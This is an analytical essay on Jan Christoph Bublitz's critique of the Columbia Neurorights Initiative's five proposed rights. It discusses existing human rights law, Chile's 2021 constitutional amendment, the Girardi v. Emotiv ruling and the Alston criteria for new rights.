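# Jan Christoph Bublitz's critique of neurorights: "Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance"

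## The neurorights proposals and the law they would change

Neurorights are proposed new human or constitutional rights meant to protect the brain and mind, chiefly against devices that measure or alter brain activity. The Neurorights Initiative at Columbia University promotes five of them. In "Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance" (*Neuroethics*, 2022), Jan Christoph Bublitz argued that governments should not adopt these five, that lobbying for them should stop, and that lawyers should instead develop existing human rights. Bublitz works on criminal law and human rights law at the University of Hamburg. His subtitle alludes to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who dismissed the French Revolution's declaration of rights as "nonsense upon stilts".

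Bublitz accepts that new technologies probably call for changes in the law and that devices that act on the brain can surely interfere with human rights, but he objects to the Initiative's proposed remedy.

Neurotechnology covers devices that measure the activity of the brain and nervous system, alter it, or do both at once. Adaptive deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease now in clinical use, does both. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the patient's brain, and the implant records electrical rhythms that accompany the symptoms and adjusts its stimulating current in response. Companies also sell consumer headbands that record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), and a phone app turns the signal into a score for calm or concentration. Neither product can read out a sentence that its user is thinking, but both produce neural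 data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The headband's data may go straight to a company with no doctor involved.

### Levels of law and the existing rights

A right can be set out in a statute, a constitution or an international treaty, and much of the dispute is about which of these neurorights belong in. A parliament passes a statute, such as a data protection act, by ordinary majority and can repeal it the same way. A constitution ranks above statutes. Changing it usually takes a larger majority, and in many countries a court can strike down a statute that conflicts with it. A state that ratifies a human rights treaty takes on duties under international law, and its legislature cannot change the treaty on its own.

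The upper levels are meant to bind legislatures, so that a governing majority cannot change certain matters at will. Treaties can constrain legislatures less than this suggests, because in many countries the courts apply a treaty only after parliament has written it into national law. Human rights documents also differ in legal force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is not legally binding, as Mostajo-Radji (2023) points out in *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, whereas the European Convention on Human Rights binds its member states and has its own court. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty, made many of the Declaration's guarantees binding on the states that joined it.

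None of these documents mentions neurotechnology, so the argument is about how far their general guarantees apply to it, especially those of privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity.

Article 12 of the Universal Declaration and Article 17 of the ICCPR forbid arbitrary interference with a person's privacy. The word "arbitrary" allows exceptions for a good enough public reason, such as a police search of a house with a warrant. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life, which the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted to include personal identity (Ienca 2021, *On Neurorights*).

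Freedom of thought, in Article 18 of both the Universal Declaration and the ICCPR, is stronger. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, states may sometimes restrict how people manifest their thoughts or beliefs, but may never restrict having them. This makes freedom of thought one of very few absolute human rights.

Mental integrity means protection against unwanted interference with a person's mind, by analogy with bodily integrity. Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for both. Ienca observes that the article also covers medical consent, trade in body parts, eugenics and cloning, but does not explicitly mention neurotechnology. The ICCPR has no article called mental integrity.

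The outcome of a case could depend on which of these rights a court applies. Suppose the police want to scan a suspect's brain for signs that he recognises a murder weapon. The state can try to justify the scan by the gravity of the crime if it counts as an intrusion on privacy, but cannot justify it at all if it counts as an intrusion on freedom of thought. Lawyers who think the existing rights suffice rely here on evolutive interpretation, which means reading a treaty in the light of present conditions so that it covers cases its drafters did not foresee.

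### Two lists of neurorights

The idea of a special right over one's own mind is older than the word "neurorights". In the early 2000s, the American writers Richard Boire and Wrye Sententia argued for "cognitive liberty", which Sententia defined as a right to control one's own consciousness and thought processes. In the 2010s, Bublitz argued that the law should recognise cognitive liberty, which he also called mental self-determination, as a basic human right. His version covers both using neurotechnology to alter one's own mental states and refusing it. Ienca counts Bublitz, a critic of the Initiative, among the scholars whose work laid the ground for neurorights.

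In April 2017, Marcello Ienca, an ethicist then at the University of Basel, and Roberto Andorno, of the law faculty in Zurich, published the first full list of neurorights. Their paper, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017), identified four new rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. A companion article published the same month introduced the term "neuroright". Ienca and Andorno compared trends in neurotechnology with the provisions of existing instruments, among them the Universal Declaration and the EU Charter, and concluded that existing rights were necessary but might not be sufficient. They left open how far to reconceive old rights and how far to create new ones. They also judged that all four rights met Alston's criteria, a set of tests for proposed human rights that the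 lawyer Philip Alston put forward in 1984.

The EU Charter already includes a right to mental integrity, but Ienca and Andorno define it more narrowly, as protection from illicit and harmful manipulation of a person's mental activity. The right to psychological continuity protects personal identity and the continuity of mental life from alteration by others without consent. It is meant to cover changes that neither read the mind nor plainly injure it, such as a slow shift in someone's preferences that the person never notices.

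*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), a comment published in *Nature* on 9 November 2017, reached a much larger public. Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, and Sara Goering, a philosopher at the University of Washington, wrote it for a group of 25 researchers. The priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (the enhancement of mental abilities), and bias in algorithms. The group wanted international treaties to include clauses protecting "neurorights", and it considered regulating neural data on the model of laws that prohibit the sale of human organs. Martineau, in the Columbia University news article *Experts Call for Ethics Rules to Protect Privacy, Free Will*, also describes proposals for commissions in different cultures to set norms for enhancement, and for controls on military use like those that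 the Geneva Protocol places on chemical and biological weapons. Yuste and Goering acknowledged that years or even decades might pass before such technologies became part of daily life.

Ienca credits the *Nature* comment with moving the subject from ethical and legal analysis to policy advocacy, but faults it for not addressing the justification and limits of the new rights. He co-authored the rival list, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Still, the methods do differ, since the comment is a short piece on four areas of concern and the rival list draws on a comparison of legal instruments. Members of the wider group later set out their recommendations at greater length in *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies* (Goering, Klein, Specker Sullivan and colleagues, 2021). It kept the same four areas and proposed neurorights as one of several measures, alongside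 international summits and public guidelines.

Yuste's advocacy led to the Neurorights Initiative, whose work the NeuroRights Foundation continues. The Initiative turned the four priorities into five rights, in effect splitting "agency and identity" into a right to personal identity and a right to free will. The table matches its list with the earlier one by subject. The wording of the Initiative's rights comes from its website, as reproduced by Bublitz.

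| Subject | Ienca and Andorno | The Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's own mind | Cognitive liberty: freedom to use neurotechnology or to refuse it | Free will: "ultimate control" over one's decisions, without unknown manipulation by neurotechnology |
| Information about the mind | Mental privacy: no access to mental information without consent, whatever data it comes from | Mental privacy: neural data stay private, with strict rules on their sale, transfer and use |
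| Harm to the mind | Mental integrity: protection from illicit and harmful manipulation | No counterpart |
| Identity over time | Psychological continuity: no alteration of identity by others without consent | Personal identity: limits on technology that disrupts the sense of self |
| Enhancement | No separate right | Equal access to mental augmentation, under national and international guidelines |
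| Fairness of algorithms | No counterpart | Protection from algorithmic bias: countermeasures as the norm in machine learning |

Only mental privacy appears on both lists under the same name, and its scope differs between them. Ienca and Andorno's version would cover inferences about a person's mind drawn from ordinary behaviour, while the Initiative's wording covers data from measuring neural activity. The Initiative's five rights omit mental integrity, the only right on Ienca and Andorno's earlier list that a binding European text already guarantees by name.

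The gap is widest in the last two rows of the table, equal access and freedom from bias, which concern the fair distribution and design of technology more than the protection of anyone's mind. Ienca classes them as corollaries of the other rights and remarks that people also demand protection from algorithmic bias in finance and chatbots, which do not involve measuring brain activity. The gap for equal access is narrower than it appears in the table, because Mostajo-Radji treats access to neurotechnology as the positive side of cognitive liberty.

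These differences limit the reach of Bublitz's paper, which criticises the Initiative's five rights and cites Ienca and Andorno only as part of the scholarly debate on mental privacy. An objection to a right to free will does not automatically count against cognitive liberty, and the complaint that the Initiative skipped the study of existing law does not apply to Ienca and Andorno, who began with that study. Scholars also still use the earlier list. *Neurorights*, a 2026 article on legal reform in the global south, organises the field around that list's four rights and calls the framework the most influential one.

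### Chile's constitutional amendment

The Initiative's list got further in politics. Yuste had spoken at the Congreso del Futuro, a science festival that Chile's Congress organises, and on 7 October 2020 Senator Guido Girardi and four colleagues filed a motion to amend the constitution. *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024), a record of the Senate stages, reproduces the motion, which credits Yuste and Goering with proposing five new human rights, the same five that the Initiative promotes.

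The senators' draft amendment did not list those rights. It declared that physical and mental integrity allows people to enjoy their individual identity and their freedom, and it barred any authority or individual from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb that integrity without due consent. A separate bill, which the Senate received the same day, was to supply the detailed rules.

The amendment needed two thirds of all sitting members in each house. On 16 December 2020 the Senate approved it in general terms, with 37 of its 43 members in favour. One supporter, Senator Francisco Huenchumilla, reminded his colleagues that the constitution already protected mental integrity, and urged the committee to hear professors of constitutional law. The committee heard one, then rewrote the text, removing references to identity, freedom and consent. Reche Tello (2021), in *Nuevos derechos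 frente a la neurotecnología*, explains that identity and freedom were too hard to define, and that consent to the use of technology is often not fully free. Yuste attended the committee and accepted the new version. The Senate passed it with 39 votes and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 21 April 2021.

The houses then disagreed over how to mention the brain. On 29 July the Chamber approved a version in which physical and mental integrity included brain activity. A Senate committee rejected the change on 10 August, arguing that the phrase made brain activity look like an addition to life and integrity and might invite a narrow reading of integrity. A joint committee settled the wording. The Chamber gave final approval on 29 September, by 121 votes with 5 abstentions, according to Marca Chile's *Chile passes law to protect "neuro-rights" or brain rights* (2021). President Sebastián Piñera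 signed the amendment on 14 October 2021, and the official gazette published it on 25 October.

Bublitz gets the dates wrong when he writes that the Initiative's advice apparently led Chile's legislature to amend the constitution and adopt a "Neurorights bill" in December 2020. The Senate held only its first vote on the amendment that month, and the separate bill was still awaiting a Senate vote when Reche Tello described it in 2021.

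The final text, in the Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), adds one paragraph to Article 19, number 1, which already guaranteed the right to life and to physical and mental integrity. In the English translation hosted by the NeuroRights Foundation, the Official Journal of the Republic of Chile's *Law No. 21.383* (2021), the new paragraph begins, "Scientific and technological development will be at the service of people". Such development must respect life and "physical and mental integrity". A statute is to regulate the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using it on people (the translation has "by people", but the Spanish is *en las personas*). The statute "must especially protect brain activity, as well as the information from it".

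Chile's new constitutional paragraph names none of the Initiative's five rights. It adds to an existing right and requires the legislature to work out the details. In the editorial *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*, University of Chile researchers Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák (2021) concluded that the paragraph mostly reaffirms protection Chileans already had, because the old wording covered neural activity whether one regards it as physical or mental. They thought the senators' first draft would have made intrusive statutes harder to challenge in court, because it authorised statutes that limit the right. Chile's Supreme Court later relied on the new paragraph in a 2023 ruling on brain data, which complicates their view that it adds little.

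Bublitz calls Chile's constitutional amendment the most impactful intervention on neurorights so far, but he declines to assess it or the process behind it because he is unfamiliar with Chilean law. He remarks only that years of public and scholarly debate usually precede a constitutional change. Chile published the law a little over twelve months after the senators' motion.

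## Bublitz's objections to neurorights as a class

Bublitz raises five general objections to the Initiative's list before he examines its rights individually. None depends on the exact wording of a right, so most would still apply to a better-drafted list.

### Rights inflation

Human rights are few, and lawyers treat them as the most basic and universal legal guarantees. Bublitz argues that their political force depends partly on this scarcity. If every important interest became a human right, the category would lose its distinction and drift towards empty rhetoric. He cites the philosopher James Griffin, who observed that any group will be tempted to claim a human right to whatever it considers most important. In a footnote, Bublitz adds that enforcing a right takes courts, monitoring bodies and rapporteurs, all of which cost money. A new right therefore either competes with existing rights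 for these resources or goes unenforced, which erodes the authority of human rights in general. He concludes that nobody should multiply human rights without necessity, and that anyone who proposes a new one must show that it is needed.

The commentary *Neurorights for Incarcerated Persons* (2022) cites Bublitz and shares his worry about enforcement. But Bublitz does not name an existing right that suffered because states adopted a new one, and the history of human rights law gives some reason to doubt that new rights weaken existing ones. In *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), Yuste, Genser and Herrmann recall that the Universal Declaration led to separate treaties on torture, disappearances and racial discrimination, and on the rights of women, children and people with disabilities. Many of these treaties spell out what general guarantees mean for a particular danger or group. It would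 be hard to argue that the convention against torture weakened the older ban on torture.

Some scholars also suspect that people complain of rights inflation to block radical reform. Bublitz concedes that this criticism may have merit, but he thinks it doesn't apply to his argument because the Initiative's list is "perhaps not utopian enough" and repackages old concerns about the integrity of the person. This answer weakens his point about resources. If the proposed rights mostly repeat existing ones, states already owe people that protection, and restating it should add little to the cost of enforcement. The objection therefore counts most against rights with new content, such as equal access to mental enhancement. It justifies placing the burden of proof on the Initiative, but it cannot show that the Initiative fails to meet it.

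### Expertise and scholarship

Bublitz accepts that private citizens may campaign for almost any right they like, but he thinks researchers who invoke the authority of science should work in the relevant discipline or have its support, or at least say how far that support goes and where their own expertise ends. For a new human right, the relevant disciplines are human rights law, constitutional law and public law. The Initiative presented its list on Columbia University's website, and the list apparently came from neuroscientists. Bublitz knew of no peer-reviewed work in human rights or constitutional law that explained the meaning or scope of any of the five rights except mental privacy, and scholars disagreed about whether that should be a separate right. While he was writing, the Initiative began to cite three "seminal articles" as its basis, but these had different authors and contradicted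 one another on some points. He concludes that the list had no grounding in legal scholarship.

The Initiative's side did include a legal expert. Jared Genser, who wrote the 2021 article with Yuste and Stephanie Herrmann, is an international human rights lawyer and teaches law at Georgetown University. Yet the three define each right in only a line or so. They acknowledge that there is no international consensus on what neurorights are, and ask the United Nations to set up a commission of lawyers and scientists to agree on a definition. Genser's involvement is a better answer to the complaint about missing expertise than to the one about missing literature.

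That literature has since grown. *Cognitive frontiers*, an article on internet governance, reports that philosophers and legal scholars agree that legal responses to neurotechnology need to consider mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty. Of these, only mental privacy is on the Initiative's list. Yuste dismissed some of the criticism of neurorights as "poorly informed" in an interview for Spichak's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (2025).

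Bublitz's complaint was largely accurate in 2022, but a proposal's origin does not settle its merit. Neuroscientists may notice a danger before lawyers do. Legislators have good reason to check neuroscientists' advice with lawyers, but that is not a reason to reject it.

### Limits on democratic choice

"There is no such thing as a free right," Bublitz writes. Rights impose duties, and human and constitutional rights also take decisions away from elected majorities. He gives three examples of what the Initiative's list might cost:

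- Strict rules on neural data could obstruct beneficial research.
- Strong protection of mental privacy could keep evidence out of criminal trials.
- A right of access to mental enhancement could transform competitive job markets and education.

Bublitz concludes that people who propose rights must give legislators a special justification and an assessment of the consequences. Legislators ask scholars for advice because they know little about new technologies, so they are likely to heed a warning from a famous university.

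As an argument against neurorights, this would count against every human right, because they all limit majorities, and many people value them for that reason. The limits also vary in strictness. For example, a right to privacy would still let a parliament authorise some brain scans in criminal investigations. Bublitz's demand for an assessment of consequences is more persuasive, and later criticism of Chile's reform supports it. In *Neuroderechos en Chile*, Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) find the near-unanimous votes for the constitutional amendment worrying because they see little substantive debate behind them.

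They also describe the harm that Chile's separate neurotechnology bill could do. It defines neurotechnology so broadly that its restrictions might reach electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients' brains during surgery. Because it requires explicit consent, doctors might have to withhold these techniques from patients who cannot give it after a stroke or severe injury. It could also deny brain-computer interfaces to patients who need them to communicate. The bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. If Congress passed it and the harm became clear, legislators could fix it far more easily than a constitutional right with the same defect.

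### The claim that existing law has a gap

The Initiative's case for new rights starts from the claim, made on its website, that the challenges of neurotechnology "could scarcely be imagined" when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, and that the Declaration "consequently" has no provisions for them. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann extend this reasoning to later treaties. They write that neurotechnology raises human rights challenges the drafters of these treaties never foresaw, and that the treaties "consequently" cannot offer robust and comprehensive protection.

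Bublitz accepts the premise about 1948 but denies that the conclusion follows. Lawmakers write human rights in general terms to cover unforeseen cases. A ban on arbitrary interference with privacy does not need to list the devices it covers. Human rights law has also changed greatly since 1948, through new treaties and evolutive interpretation. A court must decide whether an interference falls within the scope of a right as lawyers understand it today, regardless of what the drafters imagined.

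He adds that the drafters' concerns were broader than the Initiative suggests. In 1947 Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher and diplomat who helped draft the Declaration, told the UN Commission on Human Rights that he feared outside forces would determine what a person is, including psychological and economic pressure and "every possible means of propaganda and social pressure". Bublitz thinks this concern easily covers technological access to the person. He also quotes a standard commentary on the ICCPR by the Austrian lawyer Manfred Nowak. Nowak interprets Article 18, which protects freedom of thought, as forbidding states to influence the conscious or subconscious mind with psychoactive drugs "or other means of manipulation". A device that stimulates the brain to change someone's beliefs would fit that description.

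This is Bublitz's strongest general objection, because it shows that existing rights can cover technologies their drafters did not foresee. It does not refute Yuste and colleagues' more modest claim that existing law is incomplete and imprecise. They concede that it "could partially cover" the problems, for instance through the broad definitions in the convention against torture. Besides a new treaty or protocol, they ask UN committees to publish general comments, which are official interpretations of existing treaties. Bublitz could welcome much of that request. A court can apply an old right to a new device through evolutive interpretation, but people may wait years for a ruling and cannot be sure how strict it will be.

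Yuste and colleagues also point out that in most countries, brain-computer interfaces that need no surgery count as consumer goods and are not subject to the rules for medical devices. This is a better example of a legal gap than the Declaration's omissions, but it concerns ordinary regulation, which is where Bublitz recommends looking for solutions.

### Neuroessentialism and neuroexceptionalism

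Bublitz argues that the word "neurorights" reflects neuroessentialism, the assumption that the final explanation of mental and social events lies in the brain. The proposed rights protect persons rather than neurons, and many of the dangers they address, such as manipulation and algorithmic bias, arise without any neurotechnology. He accepts that neuroscientists may try to explain as much as possible at the level of the brain, but objects to basing public policy on that method. He adds that in the 2000s some scholars expected neuroscience to overturn the law's ideas of free will and criminal responsibility, and that their calls for reform were unsuccessful.

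Yuste and colleagues' proposal does not require the brain to be the final explanation of anything, although they write that it "generates all of our mental and cognitive activity". A legislator who believes only that brain recordings can disclose something private already has a reason to protect them. The charge of neuroessentialism therefore applies more to the Initiative's language than to its proposed rights.

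Bublitz's more serious charge is neuroexceptionalism, the assumption that matters involving the brain need their own rules. He asks what makes neural data special compared with search histories, the movements a smartphone records, bank data or health records. If neural data are just another kind of sensitive data, the existing legal framework can accommodate them, but if they are exceptional, the Initiative has to explain why. He adds that human rights rarely concern a particular technology, and that nobody has a human right to cars, telephones or computers.

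Genetics seems to offer a counterexample, since the Council of Europe adopted the Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine in 1997 and UNESCO later issued declarations on the human genome and genetic data. Bublitz replies that these instruments dealt with problems that existing rights did not cover, such as changes to the human germline, which pass to people who are not yet born and cannot invoke rights against them. The instruments also addressed reproductive cloning and genetic discrimination. He believes that existing rights such as bodily and mental integrity adequately cover most threats from neuroscience. He also takes the later debate on gene editing as a warning that strict bans may block treatments for serious diseases and that international instruments are hard to adapt.

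The best reply to his comparison with search logs is that people have less control over their neural data. They decide what to type into a search engine, but, as Yuste and colleagues point out, they produce most neural data unconsciously and could reveal something they never chose to express. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, add that better methods may extract information from an old recording that nobody could read when the user agreed to it. They argue for "neurodata exceptionalism", by analogy with the idea that genetic data need special treatment.

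Both points are persuasive, but neither applies only to the brain. A smartwatch records a heartbeat that its wearer does not control, and future software may infer more from old location data. The two points are good reasons for strict rules on data that people reveal involuntarily. A right limited to neural data would leave out some of that data and cover brain recordings that disclose very little.

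### Girardi v. Emotiv

Bublitz found it "not easy to see" which legal case courts would decide differently under the proposed rights. A case in Chile soon came close to testing this, but it was not a full test because Chile's constitutional amendment adopted none of the Initiative's five rights.

Guido Girardi, the former senator who had led the motion for the amendment, bought a consumer EEG headset called Insight from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. He received it on 21 March 2022. He accepted the company's terms, created an account and chose the free licence, which did not let him export his recordings. Emotiv stored them on its servers.

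Girardi complained that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and commercial use of his brain data. He also objected that the company kept data for research after users closed their accounts. Emotiv answered that he had consented, that he could have asked the company to delete his data, and that the risks were hypothetical. It described its research data as anonymous statistics, which Chile's data protection law does not cover.

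The Court of Appeals in Santiago rejected his action on 24 May 2023. It found that he had agreed to the terms and had shown no concrete threat to his rights. As Pino Pino recounts in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"* (2025), the court nevertheless ordered Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to.

The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed the decision on 9 August. It began its reasoning with the amendment, which it called "a direct mandate of protection", and then cited international texts on science and human rights. It relied in more detail on Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on research involving human beings. The Court held that under this law a company needs specific consent to use a person's data for research, and that a customer's acceptance of general terms is not enough. It also considered it essential that the authorities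 examine this kind of technology before allowing its sale, and noted that the headset lacked a customs certificate.

The Court found that selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations and without an assessment by the health authority violated two guarantees in Article 19 of the constitution, physical and mental integrity (number 1) and privacy (number 4). It ordered the health and customs authorities to evaluate the device, and told Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use. It did not grant his requests that Emotiv change its privacy policy and stop selling the headset in Chile until the policy was changed.

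Yuste called the ruling one "of extreme historical importance" in an interview that the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences republished. But the Supreme Court did not need the amendment to order deletion, since the lower court had already ordered it while dismissing the case. Pino Pino argues that the Supreme Court mentioned the new paragraph without interpreting it, and that the dispute was really about data protection. Belisario and colleagues likewise think the Court could have based deletion on the existing right to have personal data erased. Even Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, who favour neurorights, write that the Court could have treated neural data as sensitive personal data by interpreting existing law. The rule on research consent also predates the amendment by 15 years.

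The amendment may have mattered more to the order for an official review. Bravo (2024) points out in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* that the health ministry and the Institute of Public Health had both told the lower court that the headset needed no authorisation for sale. He criticises the Supreme Court for overriding them without showing where they had gone wrong. The amendment's constitutional instruction to protect brain activity could help explain why the judges did so, although they did not say that the amendment required it.

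The review changed little. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the Institute classified the headset as a non-medical product outside its ordinary jurisdiction. It also defends the amendment for giving information derived from brain activity a distinct constitutional status. That status could influence future cases, but Girardi would probably have had his data deleted even without it, so the case mostly supports Bublitz.

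### The ten-year forecast

Bublitz also accuses the Initiative of mixing present dangers with science fiction. In 2022 he suspected that neurotechnology would take another decade to become sophisticated enough to cause widespread human rights concerns, so he called for thorough debate instead of "hectic lawmaking". His forecast runs until about 2032, so it is too early to judge whether he was right.

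Brain decoding in laboratories has advanced quickly. In 2025, a Stanford-led team decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. The participants had electrodes implanted in their brains and cooperated with the researchers, so this was very different from covert mind-reading. Consumer headsets can do much less. Emotiv says its Insight headset can produce performance scores, detect facial expressions and respond to trained "mental commands". Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues cite research that identified a person's age, sex and even sexual orientation from brain data, but they wrote in 2024 that reading thoughts and intentions still belonged to experimental laboratories or science fiction.

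The forecast looks weaker where it assumes that only sophisticated technology raises human rights concerns. Yuste and colleagues cite reports of Chinese primary schools that made pupils wear headsets to record their concentration. The results went to the teacher's computer and later to parents, without the children's consent. Such monitoring can intrude on a child even if the scores measure attention poorly. Girardi received his headset less than six weeks after Bublitz's paper appeared. His complaint was about who stored his recordings and what they might do with them, so it did not depend on mind-reading either.

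One lawsuit by a leading advocate of neurorights does not establish that concern is widespread, and Belisario and colleagues regard it as a staged test case. But it shows that courts may face disputes over neural data well before consumer headsets can read thoughts. Bublitz's call for patience is therefore more convincing when applied to new human rights than to ordinary rules on consent, storage and resale.

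## The five proposed rights, tested one by one

Bublitz judges the Initiative's rights by the criteria that Philip Alston proposed in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984). Alston began with a remark that Richard Bilder had made in 1968: whatever the United Nations General Assembly recognises as a human right counts, in practice, as one. Alston thought this authority was in serious danger, and he offered what his subtitle calls "a proposal for quality control". Bublitz uses five of Alston's criteria. A new human right should:

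- reflect a value of fundamental importance
- matter throughout a world of diverse value systems
- fit existing human rights law without merely repeating it
- stand a chance of very wide international agreement
- be precise enough to give people identifiable rights and duties

Bublitz admits that he applies the five criteria coarsely. But since a suitable right should meet all of them, one clear failure is enough to reject a candidate.

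### Personal identity and free will

The Initiative's proposed right to personal identity would set "boundaries" that stop technology from disrupting "the sense of self". The Initiative warns that connecting people to digital networks could blur the line between their consciousness and outside inputs. Bublitz objects that identity can mean being the same person at two points in time, having a certain character, or belonging to a group. He thinks a right that protects character and reputation would be valuable, but the law already provides much of it. Continental European countries protect personality, American privacy law offers similar protection, and Article 1 of the Oviedo Convention protects everyone's "dignity and identity". He finds "sense of self" no clearer, and asks whether the right would cover refugee children who watch their parents drown and are traumatized for life. He also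 asks whether it would forbid people who want to merge with digital technology from doing so, which would make it more of a duty than a right.

This last question matters for patients. Deep brain stimulation can cause apathy and compulsive behaviour, as Ienca and Andorno note, and some patients may accept that risk to control their symptoms. The Initiative's wording makes no exception for them. Ienca and Andorno's right to psychological continuity avoids the problem because it forbids only changes made without consent. In their 2021 article, Yuste and colleagues instead define the right to identity as control over one's "physical and mental integrity". This definition is clearer, but the EU Charter already guarantees respect for both kinds of integrity, so the right repeats existing law.

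The right to free will would give people "ultimate control" over their decisions, "without unknown manipulation" by neurotechnology. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone has ultimate control. Sceptics argue that every decision either results from causes that predate the person's birth or depends partly on chance, and that nobody controls either. If they are right, no state could deliver what the Initiative promises. Bublitz does not take sides, but he thinks legislators should avoid basing rights on permanently disputed concepts. He also rejects the idea that the law should adopt a minimal definition of free will.

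Human rights law already contains disputed concepts, such as dignity, and Bublitz accepts that every human right is vague at the edges. But he thinks the right to free will is unclear at its core. His objection is convincing for the phrase "ultimate control", but less so for the rest of the Initiative's wording. A ban on secretly steering people's decisions with a brain stimulator has a clear core, and the Initiative could keep that ban by deleting the first half of its wording.

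Bublitz thinks a similar right, against manipulation, may be worth developing, because existing rules, such as those on undue influence, may be unsystematic and leave loopholes. Lawyers need a theory of which influences count as manipulation, rather than another declaration that it is wrong, since an advertisement and an electrode can both change what someone decides. Bublitz expects cognitive scientists to be a great help in developing that theory.

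### Mental augmentation and algorithmic bias

The Initiative also wants national and international guidelines that "guarantee equality of access" to mental enhancement. Bublitz asks whether this means a right to access, a right to equality, or both. A state could achieve equality by banning an expensive implant, whereas a right to access might require it to pay for people's implant surgery.

Bublitz adds that guidelines already exist, because three international drug treaties regulate much of the most common form of enhancement, taking drugs. This answer is weak because the Initiative asked for the benefits of enhancement to be distributed fairly, and the treaties, which control the supply of drugs, do little to achieve that. Bublitz himself says the real question is whether to reform the existing rules.

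Bublitz's point about consensus is better. People in different cultures reasonably disagree about the significance of nature and the sanctity of the body, and countries have different liability rules. He would rather let countries experiment than seek a single international standard.

The Initiative wants countermeasures against algorithmic bias to become "the norm for machine learning", and it wants user groups to help design algorithms. Bublitz agrees that bias is often wrong, but asks why the right should cover algorithms and not human prejudice. A job applicant might prefer a slightly biased algorithm to a badly biased manager. Yuste and colleagues imagine a hiring algorithm that discriminates against an applicant because it misinterprets her brain data. This example involves neurotechnology, but she would have much the same complaint if the algorithm had misread her CV. Bublitz would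 deal with bias alongside other problems of artificial intelligence, such as the need for explanations and human oversight. He suggested doing this in the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which the EU has since adopted.

### Mental privacy and Article 17

Mental privacy is the only one of the five rights that Bublitz finds precise enough to support claims in concrete cases. He accepts that it is important and rejects it only because he thinks the general right to privacy already implies it, just as that right implies privacy in the bedroom. He points out that Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, in the 1890 American article that launched the modern right to privacy, wrote that the common law ordinarily lets people decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

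Yuste and colleagues argue that Article 17 of the ICCPR does not address mental privacy. They add that the General Comment on the article "fails to mention technology" and does not discuss the privacy of thoughts.

They are wrong about technology. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988) says that states should prohibit wire-tapping and electronic surveillance, and must regulate the personal information that public bodies and private companies hold on "computers, databanks and other devices". Individuals should be able to find out what these files contain and why, and to have unlawfully collected data corrected or erased. These rules easily cover a company's store of identifiable EEG recordings.

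None of the comment's eleven paragraphs mentions thoughts or the mind, as Yuste and colleagues point out, but this omission does not exclude them from Article 17's protection. The Committee interprets the article as a guarantee against "all such interferences", whether by the state or by private parties. Bublitz notes that such a short comment could not list every possible interference. His interpretation of Article 17 is therefore more plausible than theirs.

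The comment is much less helpful about how strong the protection should be. It calls privacy "necessarily relative" and allows authorities to demand information about private life when this is essential to society's interests, but it does not address whether a compulsory brain scan could ever meet that test. The comment is also outdated. In CELS's *The right to privacy* (2018), civil liberties groups called for an urgent revision to deal with digital technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union has also asked for a new comment. An updated General Comment that mentioned neural data would answer much of Yuste and colleagues' complaint without a new right.

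A separate right to mental privacy would not necessarily be stronger, either. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe wanted to make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy", with no exceptions for court orders or national security. Ienca and Andorno, who quote him, do not go that far. They see good initial reasons to allow a compulsory scan, with a warrant, when there are reasonable grounds to suspect someone of a serious crime. They are more concerned that such a scan might violate the ban on forced self-incrimination. Courts may compel a suspect to give a blood sample but not to testify, and Ienca and Andorno are unsure which of these a recording of thoughts resembles. A judge would face this problem under either the existing right to privacy or their proposed one. Bublitz wants scholars to concentrate on such questions about the scope and limits of mental privacy.

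### The comparison with organs

Bublitz says that the Initiative turned the 2017 *Nature* comment's comparison between neural data and human organs into policy advice. He calls the comparison absurd. Unlike a kidney, data can exist in many copies. The main worries about selling organs are that trade turns the body into a commodity and that poverty pushes people to sell parts of it. He considers the sale of neural data categorically different. He asks why a company should not buy recordings of its customers' motor cortex, a brain area involved in movement, to improve games that they control with brain signals.

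Bublitz is right that someone who sells a recording loses no part of the body. But a recording, unlike an organ, can be copied. The buyer can reuse or resell it for years, and the seller may never be able to get every copy back.

Artificial intelligence increases this risk. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI systems that are trained on large collections of brain data and then adapted to many tasks. Clinics and researchers have historically collected such data under tight rules, and Hanley and colleagues argue that using it to train these systems raises new ethical questions. A recording that someone sold for a game could help train a system for a purpose the player never considered. The EU's advisory group on ethics has also begun to look beyond individual devices and the privacy of neural data, according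 to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

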